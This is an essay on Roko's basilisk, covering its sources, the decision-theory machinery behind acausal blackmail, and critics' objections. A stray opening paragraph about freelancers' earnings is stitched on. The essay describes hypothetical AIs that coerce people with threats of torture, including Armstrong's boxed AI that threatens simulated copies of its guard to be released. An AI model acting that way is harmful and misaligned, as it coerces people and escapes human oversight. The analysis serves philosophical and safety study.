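Freelancers may give the earliest evidence, since they have no employment contracts to slow the adjustment and AI can now do about two in five of the projects in the index. If their total earnings hold up as that share approaches 100%, cheap AI is probably creating enough demand for the work that remains. If their earnings collapse and they can't find comparable work elsewhere, that would be a small example of what the pessimists expect for everyone.

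## Earlier ideas behind the punishing AI

Roko's basilisk has a much shorter documented history than the idea of the end of work. Roko assembled the argument in July 2010, largely from ideas that LessWrong users had been discussing for months or years. He relied on a view of personal identity that futurists had argued about by email in the 1990s, and probably also on a model of blackmail that another user, Stuart Armstrong, had written up that March.

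People often list older, more famous parallels from religion and science fiction as the basilisk's sources. Most of them probably contributed nothing to Roko's reasoning, but each shares a feature with it, and comparing them helps show which parts of the argument were new.

### Pascal's bet

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God even if reason can't settle whether God exists. His friends published the argument in 1670, after his death, in the *Pensées*. As a decision table, it looks like this:

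| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | Infinite happiness | Some lost pleasures |
| Live as an unbeliever | No infinite happiness and, in harsher versions, hell | Those pleasures kept |

Because the happiness on offer is infinite, believing has the higher expected value even for someone who thinks God very unlikely to exist.

The basilisk's punishment is enormous but finite, so its probability still matters. In a LessWrong comment in December 2010, Roko put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. At those odds, a selfish person should give away all their spare money only if the punishment would be more than 500 times as bad as losing the money, and a thousand years of torture would easily be that bad.

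Pascal knew that people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. He advised doubters to behave like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Roko's scenario avoids this difficulty because the AI requires donations, which people can make without believing anything.

A bigger difference is that people's bets can affect whether the AI exists, but not whether God does. Everyone who donates out of fear makes an AI that punishes non-donors slightly more likely to exist. If everyone refused to donate, it might never be built.

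There is little evidence that Roko started from Pascal's wager. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, attributes the comparison partly to "the temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". Roko made the comparison himself in 2020, but as a criticism. He thought his argument had the same weakness as Pascal's, because there are many possible gods to please.

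### Punishment for those who knew

In Luke's Gospel (12:47–48), Jesus says that a servant who knew what his master wanted and didn't do it will get many blows, while one who didn't know will get only a few. Christian theologians developed the idea that guilt depends on knowledge, and Catholic teaching holds that ignorance a person could not have overcome removes all blame. Some Christian and Muslim theologians have concluded that people who never hear of the true religion can be saved, but those who hear of it and reject it go to hell.

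That last version is closer to Roko's scenario than Luke's is, because Luke's ignorant servant still gets a beating. Roko thought the future might be "a world of fun and plenty" for people who ignored the risks from AI and a living hell for some who tried to reduce them.

If a punishment applies only to people who know about it, telling them about it puts them at risk. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), Annie Dillard retells a story about an Inuit hunter who asks a missionary whether he would have gone to hell if he had never known about God and sin. The missionary says no, and the hunter asks why he told him. Some readers of Roko's post made the same complaint about Roko.

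The reasons for the punishment differ, however. Luke's servant gets more blows because he is more to blame, while Roko's AI targets people who know about it because a threat can't influence anyone who has never thought of it. Roko himself called the punishment unjust. He could have worked out the idea from incentives alone, without drawing on the Bible.

### Three science fiction stories

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. AM can think, but it is trapped in its own machinery with nothing worthwhile to do, and it hates humanity for making it that way.

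AM would torture people even if nobody had ever predicted it, because it wants to hurt them. Roko's AI would then have no reason to, since its punishment is meant to make people donate because they foresee it. AM also resents people for creating it, while Roko's AI punishes them for not helping to create it, so anyone who feared an AM would do better to obstruct AI research than to fund it.

The basilisk's name comes from David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988). Robbo, a racist terrorist, sprays a lethal image called the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood, wearing goggles that break up his view of it. When the police catch him, four of them look at his stencil and die. Later, in his cell, the image comes together in Robbo's memory, and he dies too. According to *BLIT (short story)*, an encyclopedia article, the image triggers thoughts that the mind is physically or logically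 incapable of thinking. In a later story in the series, published in the magazine Lightspeed, a teacher tells pupils that the patterns' inventor accidentally looked at one and died.

Langford's image, the Parrot, and Roko's argument are both supposed to harm people simply by entering their minds. The Parrot kills anyone who sees it, whatever they believe, whereas Roko's argument can put people at risk only if they understand it. A commenter on Roko's original post pointed out the likeness to Langford's "BLIT". For months people mostly called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post", and the name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in February 2011. So Langford influenced how people talked about the argument, and perhaps how frightening it sounded, but not the argument itself.

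Egan (2008), in *Crystal Nights*, comes closer. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns an extraordinarily fast processor and wants to use it to evolve conscious AI. He tries to hire a researcher, Julie Dehghani, and tells her that the race to build AI will decide "between Godhood and enslavement". She is appalled by how much suffering the evolution would involve. On her way out, she jokes about an updated Pascal's wager, in which people flatter every transhumanist they meet because one of them might become a god. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.)

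Daniel goes ahead without Julie. He has ten million simulated creatures erased to make room for a few thousand promising ones, and his assistant destroys the survivors' crops to force them to become cleverer. Egan's story therefore includes both a future god whom people could benefit from pleasing in advance and a creator who makes simulated minds suffer for what he considers a good cause. Egan doesn't connect the two. Nobody threatens Julie, and the AIs are the ones who suffer.

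Roko recommended "Crystal Nights" to other LessWrong users when the joke came up in a discussion. He probably did this before he wrote his own post, since he left the site and deleted his comments soon after it. Of the three stories, this one is the most likely to have influenced his reasoning, but the fact that he read it is weak evidence that it did.

### Whether a perfect copy of you is you

None of these earlier ideas explains how an AI could punish someone who died long before anyone built it. In Roko's argument, the AI could simulate the dead person and punish the simulation, but that leaves open why anyone alive today should care what happens to it.

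Members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, had argued about this for years. They mainly wanted to know whether a person would survive uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. *The Copy Question* (Newstrom, 1999) describes the standard case, in which someone duplicates your body and gives the duplicate's brain all your memories and thoughts. Some members said it would then be all right to kill the original, because you would still be alive. They thought anyone who objected must believe in a soul that had failed to transfer. Others replied that they wanted to avoid dying, and that a surviving copy would not prevent their death.

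Finney (1997), in *Re: The Copy Paradox*, gave the main argument for the copy view, which is that if identity is a pattern of processing, reproducing the pattern reproduces the identity. The simplest argument against it comes from another member, Randall, whom Jenkins (1998) quotes in *Re: Uploading*. Randall argued that a perfect copy of him "is not me", because he would go on living if the copy were killed.

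Part of the disagreement is about the word "same". Two new copies of a book are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two books, so they are not numerically identical. Everyone on the list could agree that the duplicate was qualitatively identical to the original, but they disagreed about whether that was enough for survival.

Newstrom thought it wasn't, and said he would go on trying to survive even after someone had copied him. He would accept only an upload that replaced his neurons one at a time with mechanical ones. But he then noticed that if somebody built a second brain out of the discarded neurons, that brain would also feel that it was him.

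The copy view reached LessWrong mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already discussing uploading and identity on the Extropians mailing list in September 1997, and in 2008 he published essays arguing that a person's identity doesn't lie in particular atoms. Philosophers had discussed very similar cases before the Extropians. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), for example, examines a machine that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. RationalWiki, a website highly critical of LessWrong, therefore gives the Extropians too much credit when it suggests that this conception of identity originated on their mailing list.

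Roko's argument is stronger if the copy view is true. Suppose a donor dies in 2050 and an AI tortures a simulation of her in 2100. If the simulation is her, she has a selfish reason to donate more while she is alive. If it is only someone exactly like her, the torture happens to somebody else. She might still want to prevent it out of compassion, as she would for a stranger, but she would not be in danger herself, and an AI that understood this would gain much less by making the threat.

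To count as the donor, the simulation may have to match her more closely than any AI could manage. Finney added a restriction the same day, when Newstrom asked whether he would become a slave if a copy of him went free. Finney said no, because he wanted a copy that was updated with his mental state in real time, and even one made a few minutes earlier would not be good enough. By that standard, a simulation that wakes up in a torture chamber in 2100 is not the donor who died in 2050. Roko's argument needs a looser version of the copy view, in which the simulation is still you even though it has experiences you never had.

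People who expect to be alive when the AI arrives can feel threatened without accepting any theory about copies, because the AI could punish them directly.

### An AI that says it has simulated you

Armstrong devised a threat that could frighten even people who don't care about their copies. In "The AI in a box boxes you", posted on LessWrong on 2 February 2010, a human called Dave guards an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. The AI threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. It says it will put every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and torture only those that refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box, since he could be one of the copies.

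If there are three million copies and Dave can't tell whether he is one of them, it seems he should put the chance that he is the original at 1 in 3,000,001. It then looks almost certain that he will be tortured if he refuses. The threat doesn't require him to believe that a copy of him is him, because he may already be a copy.

A commenter pointed out that Adam Elga's philosophy paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004) had already made much the same argument. In the paper, Dr Evil learns that someone has just created a duplicate of him, which will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

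Many of Armstrong's readers were unimpressed. Some doubted that an AI could reconstruct a person's mind from a typed conversation. Others said they would destroy the machine at once, and that an AI able to simulate them would predict this and never make the threat.

RationalWiki notes that Roko didn't use the "you might be the simulation" argument. But another comment under Armstrong's post describes something very close to the basilisk, a future AI that punishes people for not having helped it earlier. The commenter suggests that the AI wouldn't have to torture anyone before Dave could switch it off, because it could commit itself to doing so later if it ever escaped by other means. However, readers kept adding comments for years, so this one may be later than Roko's post.

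### The baron's threat

On 10 March 2010, Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* set out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a recent workshop. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. If he reveals it, they each lose 100 units of utility. If she pays, 10 units transfer from her to him.

The baron can choose among four tactics. For each one, he assumes that the countess knows he has adopted it and works out her best reply:

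| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Tell whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Tell only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last tactic, blackmail, is the only one that earns the baron anything. Carrying out the threat would ruin him too, but she pays, so he never has to do it. Armstrong adds that the baron could also threaten to boil himself in burning tar, and the blackmail would still work as long as he could really commit himself to it.

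The most puzzling feature of Roko's AI is that it would torture people who failed to donate, even though doing so would waste resources once the AI exists. The baron's threat has the same problem, because exposing the affair would be a disaster for him. In both cases, the threat can be worth making only if the blackmailer is committed to carrying it out and the victim knows that.

The baron also has to act after the countess, so that he can respond to what she did, and she has to treat his tactic as something she can't influence. A future AI would certainly act after today's donors, but it is much less clear that the donors should treat its policy as fixed. One of the first questions in the comments was why the countess couldn't commit to never paying.

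RationalWiki credits the post with introducing "acausal blackmail", meaning threats between agents who can't affect or contact each other. Armstrong doesn't use the phrase in the post. His baron can tell the countess what he will do, and in the version with AIs, the AIs exchange source code. An AI that doesn't exist yet can do neither, so its victims would have to work out the threat for themselves.

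Other people were apparently considering similar ideas in private. One workshop participant mentioned hearing of rough drafts on related ideas at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. According to RationalWiki, people at the Singularity Institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010, when Roko was an intern there. If so, Roko may have been the first to publish the idea, though someone else had already thought of it.

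## Roko's argument step by step

Roko posted his argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He wrote it for people who already knew the site's ideas about rational choice. The argument depends on those ideas, because without them an AI would seem to gain nothing by punishing people for what they had failed to do decades earlier. The ideas grew out of two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

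### Two boxes and a predictor

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a player stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only box B. Before going away, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if she expected the player to leave box A behind, and otherwise left box B empty.

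| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and the player's choice cannot change that. Under causal decision theory, the player should therefore take both.

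But people who take only box B do far better. They have a 99% chance of finding the million, so they get $990,000 on average. People who take both boxes get a guaranteed $1,000 and a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000 on average. With these sums, taking one box pays more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts, Nozick argued that both ways of reasoning seem valid, and philosophers have never agreed on which is wrong. Defenders of causal decision theory know that its followers tend to leave with $1,000, but they reply that the predictor rewards irrational people and that a rational person unlucky enough to meet her should still take the extra money.

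Under evidential decision theory, which favors taking a single box, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. This rule leads to bad decisions in other cases. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a lesion in some people's arteries caused both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Learning that you had decided not to smoke would be good news, since it would suggest that you don't have the lesion. But the decision would deprive you of a pleasure without protecting you from cancer.

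Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would take one box and also smoke in the imaginary world. His timeless decision theory treats the two cases differently because the predictor has a model of the player's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other. In the same way, the player's reasoning can't end in "take both" while an accurate model of it ends in "take one". So she should choose as if she were setting the answer in both places. If the answer is "take one", box B almost certainly contains a million dollars.

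Yudkowsky and Soares were describing functional decision theory, a later theory in the same family that treats these cases the same way. Timeless decision theory itself was unfinished. RationalWiki points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it left the formal statement for later.

A follower of causal decision theory could also win the million by making a binding promise before the predictor arrived, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. Followers of timeless decision theory can win it without a promise, because they do what they would have wanted to commit themselves to. This is important for Roko's argument because an AI can't promise anything before it exists.

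### Playing against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. LessWrong's article on the basilisk uses these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You both get $10 | You get nothing and they get $15 |
| You defect | You get $15 and they get nothing | You both get $1 |

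If the other player cooperates, you get $15 by defecting or $10 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting or nothing by cooperating. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting. If both players follow it, they get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in a separate room, going through the same reasoning. You will either both cooperate and get $10 or both defect and get $1. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice and you would gain by defecting whatever your copy did. Timeless decision theory recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning determines both choices and $10 is better than $1.

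The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. Cooperating corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind, and your copy's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million in box B.

Timeless decision theory recommends cooperating only with players whose reasoning is similar enough to yours. If the other player decides by tossing a coin, it recommends defecting, because your reasoning has no connection to the result. Many real opponents would fall somewhere between a coin and a copy of you. With LessWrong's payoffs, cooperating has a higher average payoff if the other player reasons enough like you that your moves match more than 62.5% of the time.

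Software, unlike people, often has exact copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question in its tests of AI systems about two exact copies playing the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky became interested in decision theory because he thought that people who didn't fully understand it might build AI whose behaviour was erratic or hard to predict.

### How Bob could threaten Alice

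If two agents can cooperate because each can predict the other, they can do so from far apart, or even if they live at different times. This is called acausal trade. For example, suppose one civilisation cares about forests and another about music, and they are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Each might work out that a civilisation like the other probably exists and reasons the same way. The music lovers could then protect some forests, expecting the forest lovers to reach the same conclusion and write some music. Oesterheld argues that people could cooperate like this with distant civilisations if the universe is large enough to contain them.

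Acausal blackmail depends on the same kind of prediction but uses a threat. LessWrong's article explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, but she knows his source code exactly and is certain he will exist one day. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't.

For example, suppose Alice has founded a library and cares what happens to it after her death. Leaving Bob the money would lower her utility by 10 units and raise his by 10. If Bob burned down the library, Alice would count that as a loss of 100 units, and Bob would lose 1 unit in time and trouble.

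If Bob follows causal decision theory, he can't threaten her. By the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or not. If she hasn't, burning the library would cost him 1 and wouldn't bring him any money, so he leaves it alone. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money, even though Bob might wish he had been able to frighten her.

If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he takes into account how Alice made her decision. She went through his code in her head to find out what he would do, so her prediction and his decision are results of the same calculation, like the numbers on the two calculators. He therefore compares what happens under each result:

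| What Bob does if Alice leaves nothing | What Alice does after reading his code | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the library alone | Keeps her money | 0 | 0 |
| Burns the library | Leaves him the money | 10 | −10 |

Bob does better if he is the kind of agent who would burn the library. He loses nothing if the threat works, because he only has to carry it out when Alice refuses. The baron in Armstrong's model of blackmail profited from the same kind of commitment, but he could tell the countess about it, while Bob relies entirely on Alice's ability to read his code.

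This resembles Newcomb's problem with Alice as the predictor and Bob as the player. Alice hands over a large sum if she predicts Bob would be willing to give up a small one. Unlike Newcomb's player, who can't see into box B, Bob can see whether Alice left the money. If she didn't, he knows the threat has failed before he decides whether to carry it out.

Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's theory, gives Bob a reason to burn the library anyway. Under this theory, he chooses the best policy, a complete plan for every situation he might face, and sticks to it. Burning the library whenever Alice leaves nothing could be the best policy, even though he would lose each time he burned it.

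*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a related case in which the blackmailer does the predicting. A researcher steals a copy of an AI's original source code, uses it to predict how the AI will respond to blackmail, and then decides whether to release a virus. The AI can rewrite itself after the theft, but the researcher still has the old code. In both cases, one side's knowledge of the other's code replaces the communication that blackmail normally requires.

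Nobody has proved that a timeless or updateless Bob can blackmail Alice, although the example makes it look as though he can. The table assumes that Alice will pay whenever the punishment would be worse for her than paying, but most critics of Roko's argument think that a sensible Alice would refuse.

### An AI that wants to exist sooner

Roko replaced Bob with a superintelligence and Alice with people who knew about the risks from AI. To explain why a benevolent machine would threaten anyone, he used coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

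Yudkowsky proposed CEV because people can't fully describe what they value and may be wrong about some of it. If someone had built an AI in 1700 to enforce the moral views of the time, it might still be protecting slavery. Under CEV, an AI would instead follow humanity's better-informed judgment, which leaves room for moral progress. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) lists CEV among the candidates for the best way to give an AI good values, but warns that it may be very hard to implement. Yudkowsky has described the proposal as obsolete since 2004, the year he published it, but according to RationalWiki, people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

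Roko's first premise is that an AI with these values would want to exist as soon as possible. More than 150,000 people die every day. If the AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, and an hour's delay more than 6,000. An AI that only added up benefits and harms might decide that torturing a few hundred people was worthwhile if their fear of torture brought the AI into existence an hour earlier. Donations could also affect whether a good AI ever arrived, since humanity might destroy itself first.

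With this premise, Roko assumed that humanity's extrapolated values would be utilitarian enough to allow torture for the greater good. If people knew more and thought better, they might well agree that nobody should ever be tortured for that reason, and then an AI following CEV wouldn't do it. Roko also made the threat conditional on the AI being "an acausal decision-maker", meaning it would have to reason like the timeless Bob.

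His second premise is that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but didn't give 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. By the reasoning in Bob's case, an AI that nobody has built yet can be committed in this sense without ever making a promise. If its way of making decisions would lead it to punish people, anyone who predicts this correctly can respond to the threat long before the AI exists.

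The demand for 100% is extreme. Someone who gave away $15,000 of a $20,000 disposable income would be very generous by ordinary standards, but the AI would still punish them for keeping the other $5,000. The demand makes sense as blackmail, because a blackmailer who expects the victim to give in will ask for as much as the victim is willing to pay.

Roko also suggested a different cut-off, imagining a living hell for "say, the least generous half" of the people then trying to reduce existential risk. Everyone could in principle meet the 100% rule, but this cut-off would leave just as many people in danger even if they all doubled their donations.

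Roko suggested that the AI might simulate donors who had died before it existed, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulations for it. This part of the threat relies on the copy view.

The third premise is that people who have thought about the threat are the most likely targets. Bob could threaten Alice only because she could read his code. Nobody in 2010 could read a future superintelligence's code, but Roko claimed that people who had considered his argument would have a better chance of simulating the AI in their minds.

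The second and third premises don't fit together perfectly, because Roko's wording includes people who knew about existential risks but had never imagined a punishing AI, and the threat couldn't have influenced them. The argument is stronger if it applies only to people who have considered the threat.

Those people can't easily escape by giving more to avoid punishment. Roko noted that thinking this way would show that threats worked on them, which would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them. He called this "nasty" and thought the punishment was the sort of injustice that a utilitarian would commit.

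### The lottery ticket

The title of Roko's post refers to a problem he had described the day before in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. He argued there that markets pay people for being useful to strangers but charities don't. A large donation might help billions of people by a tiny amount each, which they will hardly notice, but it takes money and attention from the donor's friends, partner and children, who may resent it. Roko wrote that someone vitally important in the movement to reduce existential risk had come under pressure from a partner to do less, and that his own relationships with his family had suffered.

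Giving too much was already hurting donors, and Roko now thought a future AI might punish them for giving too little. He proposed his "Quantum Billionaire Trick" as a way to solve both problems for the price of a lottery ticket.

Roko's proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that, under this interpretation, all the possible outcomes of a quantum measurement occur. People often describe these outcomes as separate branches of the world. If this is right, a person who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. Roko suggested committing firmly to giving any winnings to AI research. A version of the donor in some branch would then give a fortune, and Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain. In the other branches, the donor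 would lose only the price of the ticket and could spend the rest of their money on their family.

Besides the many-worlds interpretation, the trick requires that the winner in another branch count as the same person as the loser in this one, which is another form of the copy view. The draw also has to depend on quantum events, or the same numbers might come up in almost every branch. A donor could avoid this problem by choosing the ticket's numbers with a quantum random number generator.

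It is harder to see why the AI would accept the ticket as payment. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $100 million. Averaged over all the branches, the donor gives $1 to AI research, half as much as if they had donated the $2 directly. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* discusses a similar gamble, in which a coin toss leads either to survival or to a 98% chance of catastrophe. The average chance of catastrophe is 49% whether the coin is quantum or ordinary. A quantum coin only guarantees that both results happen, so at least one branch survives. Roko's trick would therefore satisfy an AI that cared whether some version of the donor had given a fortune, but it shouldn't satisfy one that cared about the average, as a utilitarian normally would.

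Roko's full scheme also involved acausal trades with AIs that didn't share human values in other branches. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

### What Roko concluded

The lottery ticket was a way for individual donors to protect themselves. Roko also concluded that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasoned like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values. He thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would produce a machine that tortured some of the people who had tried hardest to help.

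Most retellings reverse Roko's conclusion by presenting the basilisk as an argument for helping to build the AI or funding people who want to. RationalWiki, for example, introduces it as something like a futurist version of Pascal's wager, which suggests that people should financially support such projects, although the same article later reports that Roko wanted to change the plan. Roko's argument and the retellings both start from the claim that such an AI would punish people who hadn't helped it. That claim alone is no reason to help, and someone who makes it may be trying to stop the AI from being built.

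Bensinger's 2015 post quotes an exchange between Roko and a commenter called Gerard. Gerard objected that threats of torture wouldn't bring in more money, but would lead people to form a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" and storm the gates of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded to create a safe superintelligence. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with something that "can't use negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risks.

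The two versions differ mainly in whether people have a choice about building the AI. If it will arrive whatever anyone does, someone who believes the threat and cares only about their own safety should help it. If people can still decide what to build, they would all be better off choosing a different design, which would remove the threat. Roko was writing for a community that included some of the people who hoped to make that decision, so it made sense for him to treat the design as open. RationalWiki's summary calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable", which rules out choosing a different design, as he recommended.

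Later versions of the basilisk often leave out CEV. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes how people have replaced it with a much simpler goal that depends on the AI's own existence. An AI with that goal wouldn't need to justify torture as benevolent, so these versions avoid the doubt about whether humanity's better judgment would allow it. But they also lose the original reason for building the AI, which was that it would do enormous good for everyone else.

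## Why most critics think the threat fails

Most commenters on Roko's 2010 post rejected his argument, and LessWrong's article on the basilisk reports that scepticism has grown since. A defender can answer most of the objections individually, but answering them all together is much harder because a reply to one often strengthens another.

### Nothing to gain from punishing

Once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources without changing what they had already done. In a 2014 comment on Reddit, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk.

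Defenders of the threat reply that the AI might not follow causal decision theory. The most developed alternative is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated with their two calculators. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of a fixed mathematical function wherever anyone computes it, including in the head of an accurate predictor. If people in 2010 correctly worked out what the AI would do, then an AI that decided against punishment would also make it true that those people had expected none. Yudkowsky agrees that this kind of reasoning weakens the obvious objection.

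However, nobody has finished the theory. Its followers have to imagine that a function gives an answer it does not give, which is like imagining that seven is even. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledged in 2015 that there was no fully satisfactory way to do this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains the difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent who supposed that the function gave a different answer could conclude that a box was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square.

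Schwarz also gives an example in which functional decision theory seems to recommend something absurd. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man might never have been born, and he is glad to exist, so the theory tells him to have children. Roko's AI would reason in much the same way, since it already exists and would make itself worse off in order to have come into existence. Anyone who thinks the man is making a mistake has some reason to think the AI would be making one too. This makes it less likely that a superintelligence would arrive at the basilisk's policy through intelligence alone, though somebody could still build a dangerous AI that reasons badly.

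### Bluffing would be cheaper

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2014 was that the AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than actually carry it out. Suppose 1,000 people have thought about the basilisk, and 100 of them are frightened enough to give one unit of resources each. Punishing each of the other 900 would use 0.01 units. The AI gains 100 units whether or not it punishes anyone, but carrying out the threat would leave it with only 91.

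Carrying out the threat makes sense only if donors could tell in advance whether an AI would carry it out or was bluffing, and would have given nothing to a bluffer. Alice could tell because she had Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player does best by convincing the other player that they will cooperate only with a cooperator, and then defecting anyway. Two AIs that knew each other's workings very well, and badly wanted to cooperate, might rule out such cheating. A person would have to make the same enormous effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them. Yudkowsky doubts that any human could do it, and asks why anyone would try.

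Some LessWrong users reply that people don't need to understand the whole AI, only the short piece of reasoning it uses to decide whether to punish. They argue that anyone who has understood Roko's argument already has that reasoning in mind.

But people can understand a piece of reasoning without knowing whether the AI will act on it. An AI could follow Roko's argument exactly as a person does, notice that nobody outside can see what it decides next, and save its resources by not carrying out the punishment. To rule this out, people would need to know about the rest of its mind, and Yudkowsky thinks they don't.

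I think this is the hardest objection to answer, because it holds even if the AI follows functional decision theory perfectly. Yudkowsky said he had further objections but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round the ones he had given. He may well have had them, but nobody can assess an objection they haven't heard, and some worried readers have wondered whether he was only trying to reassure them.

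### Refusing to pay

A blackmailer has no reason to threaten somebody who will never give in. LessWrong's article therefore recommends a credible commitment to always refuse, even when giving in would be better in the short term. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested in his first reply to Roko that people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through an example called the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours will stop it. She is very good at predicting people, and she runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

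Someone who has just received her letter seems to have a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Followers of causal decision theory pay, and so do followers of evidential decision theory. The blackmailer knows this, so she sends them letters. A follower of functional decision theory compares the two policies as a whole. Suppose the blackmailer makes a mistake with 0.09% of the people who would refuse, and sends them letters too:

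| Policy | Chance of getting a letter | Loss after getting one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Refusing is $100 better on average, although it is disastrous for the few people who get a letter by mistake. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that a follower of functional decision theory would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

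The best defense of the threat uses the same arithmetic. If the punishment is a billion times as bad as giving in, refusal is the better policy only if the AI punishes fewer than one in a billion of the people who refuse. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger against an ordinary blackmailer than against one who threatens something like hell. A critic can answer that a superintelligence would rarely mistake a refuser for someone who would give in, and would have no reason to waste resources punishing one. That is plausible, but nobody can show that the error rate would be below one in a billion.

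Another difficulty is that the blackmailer in the example chooses her victims one at a time, while Roko's AI might have a single policy for everyone. Suppose the AI gains ten units from each person who gives in and loses one for each person it punishes. If 91 people out of 1,000 give in, it gains 910 units and loses 909 punishing the rest, which leaves it one unit ahead. A person who refused could then suffer because enough other people gave in. But this works only if the AI can't tell in advance who will refuse, and it would still do better by bluffing.

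The defender might also say that the AI's commitment is already fixed, like that of Armstrong's baron, so people can only adapt to it. Yudkowsky thinks it is foolish to reward someone just for committing first. In his example, two people must agree on how to split a sum of money or both get nothing. If he considers $5 a fair share for the other player but that player insists on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets just under $5 on average and gains nothing by being stubborn. A blackmailer's fair share is presumably zero, so by the same reasoning the probability of paying one should be zero.

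### Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

Schwarz thinks it is "insane" to refuse to pay a blackmailer once the threat has been made. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying $1 once and who will never face such a choice again. People who refuse get fewer blackmail letters, but this person already has one, so "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept.

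He also points out that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. If someone is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing is the rational choice under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone.

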